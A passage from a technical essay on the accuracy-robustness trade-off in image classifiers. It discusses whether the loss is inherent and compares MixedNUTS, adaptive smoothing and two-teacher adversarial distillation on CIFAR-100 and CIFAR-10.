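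The CIFAR-100 mixture does almost 20 points better than a coin flip, so the images that $h$ classifies robustly cannot all, once attacked, look like the clean images it misclassifies. This rules out a trade-off as severe as the one in the example, at least between these two models. There may still be a milder limit, where the first few points of clean accuracy sacrifice little robustness and later ones sacrifice more. The larger loss of robustness with adaptive smoothing would fit that pattern, but weaknesses of the method could equally explain it.

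More data would not necessarily remove such a limit. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified networks that learn a task from examples in their input, with data drawn from bell-shaped clusters. Outside a special case, adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. This result also assumes an idealised distribution.

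Whether photographs are like these examples depends on whether their classes overlap when an attacker can perturb the images. In the example with 900 fragile features, any point can come from either class, which violates the assumption behind the existence theorem. For the benchmark datasets, Bai and colleagues rely on Yang and colleagues (2020), who argued that a classifier could be both accurate and robust there. If so, the remaining loss is not inherent in the images, though a network may still need far more examples than anyone has to avoid it.

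Both readings can be partly right. *VanillaBench* reports that the newest robust models are closer to standard accuracy than early ones, which suggests that training caused some of the accuracy loss. It also finds that the gap remains substantial, especially on harder datasets like CIFAR-100. Current experiments cannot determine how much of that gap is unavoidable.

### Training one network from both models

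Two networks joined by an averaging step count as one larger network, so a single network can match the mixture if it is large enough. The practical question is whether training can produce a network of ordinary size that does so. Knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a finished "teacher" network, offers some evidence.

Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, use a standard teacher for clean images and a robust teacher for attacked ones. If $S$, $G$ and $H$ are the probabilities that the student, the standard teacher and the robust teacher assign to the classes, the loss is

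$$w_g\,\text{KL}\big(S(x),G(x)\big)+w_h\,\text{KL}\big(S(x+\delta),H(x+\delta)\big),$$

where KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and $\delta$ is a perturbation that fools the student. During training, it is always clear which teacher to follow, because the trainer creates the attacks. At inference, the student has to classify both kinds of image without knowing which it has.

Two adjustments stop either teacher from dominating. The first balances how informative the teachers' predictions are, which Zhao and colleagues measure as $\log C$ minus the entropy of the predicted probabilities, where $C$ is the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, this was 2.25 for the standard teacher, close to the maximum of 2.30, and 1.34 for the robust one. They change the teachers' temperatures during training until the two values are nearly equal, ending at 1.25 and 1.32. This makes the standard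 model much less confident, whereas MixedNUTS makes it completely certain. The second adjustment gives more weight to the teacher from which the student has learned proportionally less so far.

The table shows their CIFAR-100 results. RSLAD is an earlier distillation method that uses only a robust teacher.

| Network and training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard teacher (WideResNet-22-6) | 76.65% | 0.00% |
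| Robust teacher (WideResNet-70-16) | 60.96% | 30.03% |
| ResNet-18, standard training | 75.18% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 57.75% | 23.26% |
| ResNet-18, RSLAD | 58.25% | 26.50% |
| ResNet-18, both teachers | 65.08% | 23.98% |

The student with two teachers beats the TRADES network of the same size on both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with the RSLAD student, it gains 6.83 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.52 points of robust accuracy, or 0.37 robust points lost per clean point gained. That is slightly less than the 0.40 lost by adaptive smoothing on the same dataset, and the student runs only one small network. MixedNUTS loses much less, at 0.11. On CIFAR-10, where all these methods have less clean accuracy to recover, the student loses 0.84 robust points per clean point gained and MixedNUTS loses 0.71.

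These trade-offs come from models of very different size and quality, so they are only a rough guide. Choosing randomly between the student's teachers, with the odds set to match the student's clean accuracy, would give 22.1% robust accuracy, only 1.8 points less than the student. A good mixture of those teachers would probably be considerably more robust than the student, but it would need far more computation.

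The way Zhao and colleagues chose their models also favours clean accuracy. For each method, they kept the checkpoint with the highest average of clean and robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, that average is 37.59% for the standard ResNet-18, which has no robustness, and 37.96% for one trained with ordinary adversarial training. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) observes that an earlier version of the two-teacher method achieves high clean accuracy but is seldom the most robust. Bai and colleagues call the results of distilling from a standard and a robust classifier impressive, but object that the process is time-consuming.

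A better test would be to train a student as large as $h$ from the two classifiers in MixedNUTS, then attack the student and the mixture equally hard. If the student matched the mixture, the extra mistakes that $h$ makes at nearly the same robustness would clearly be a failure of training. If the student did worse, the result would be less clear, because the training schedule might be wrong for its size, as it probably was for the larger TRADES network.
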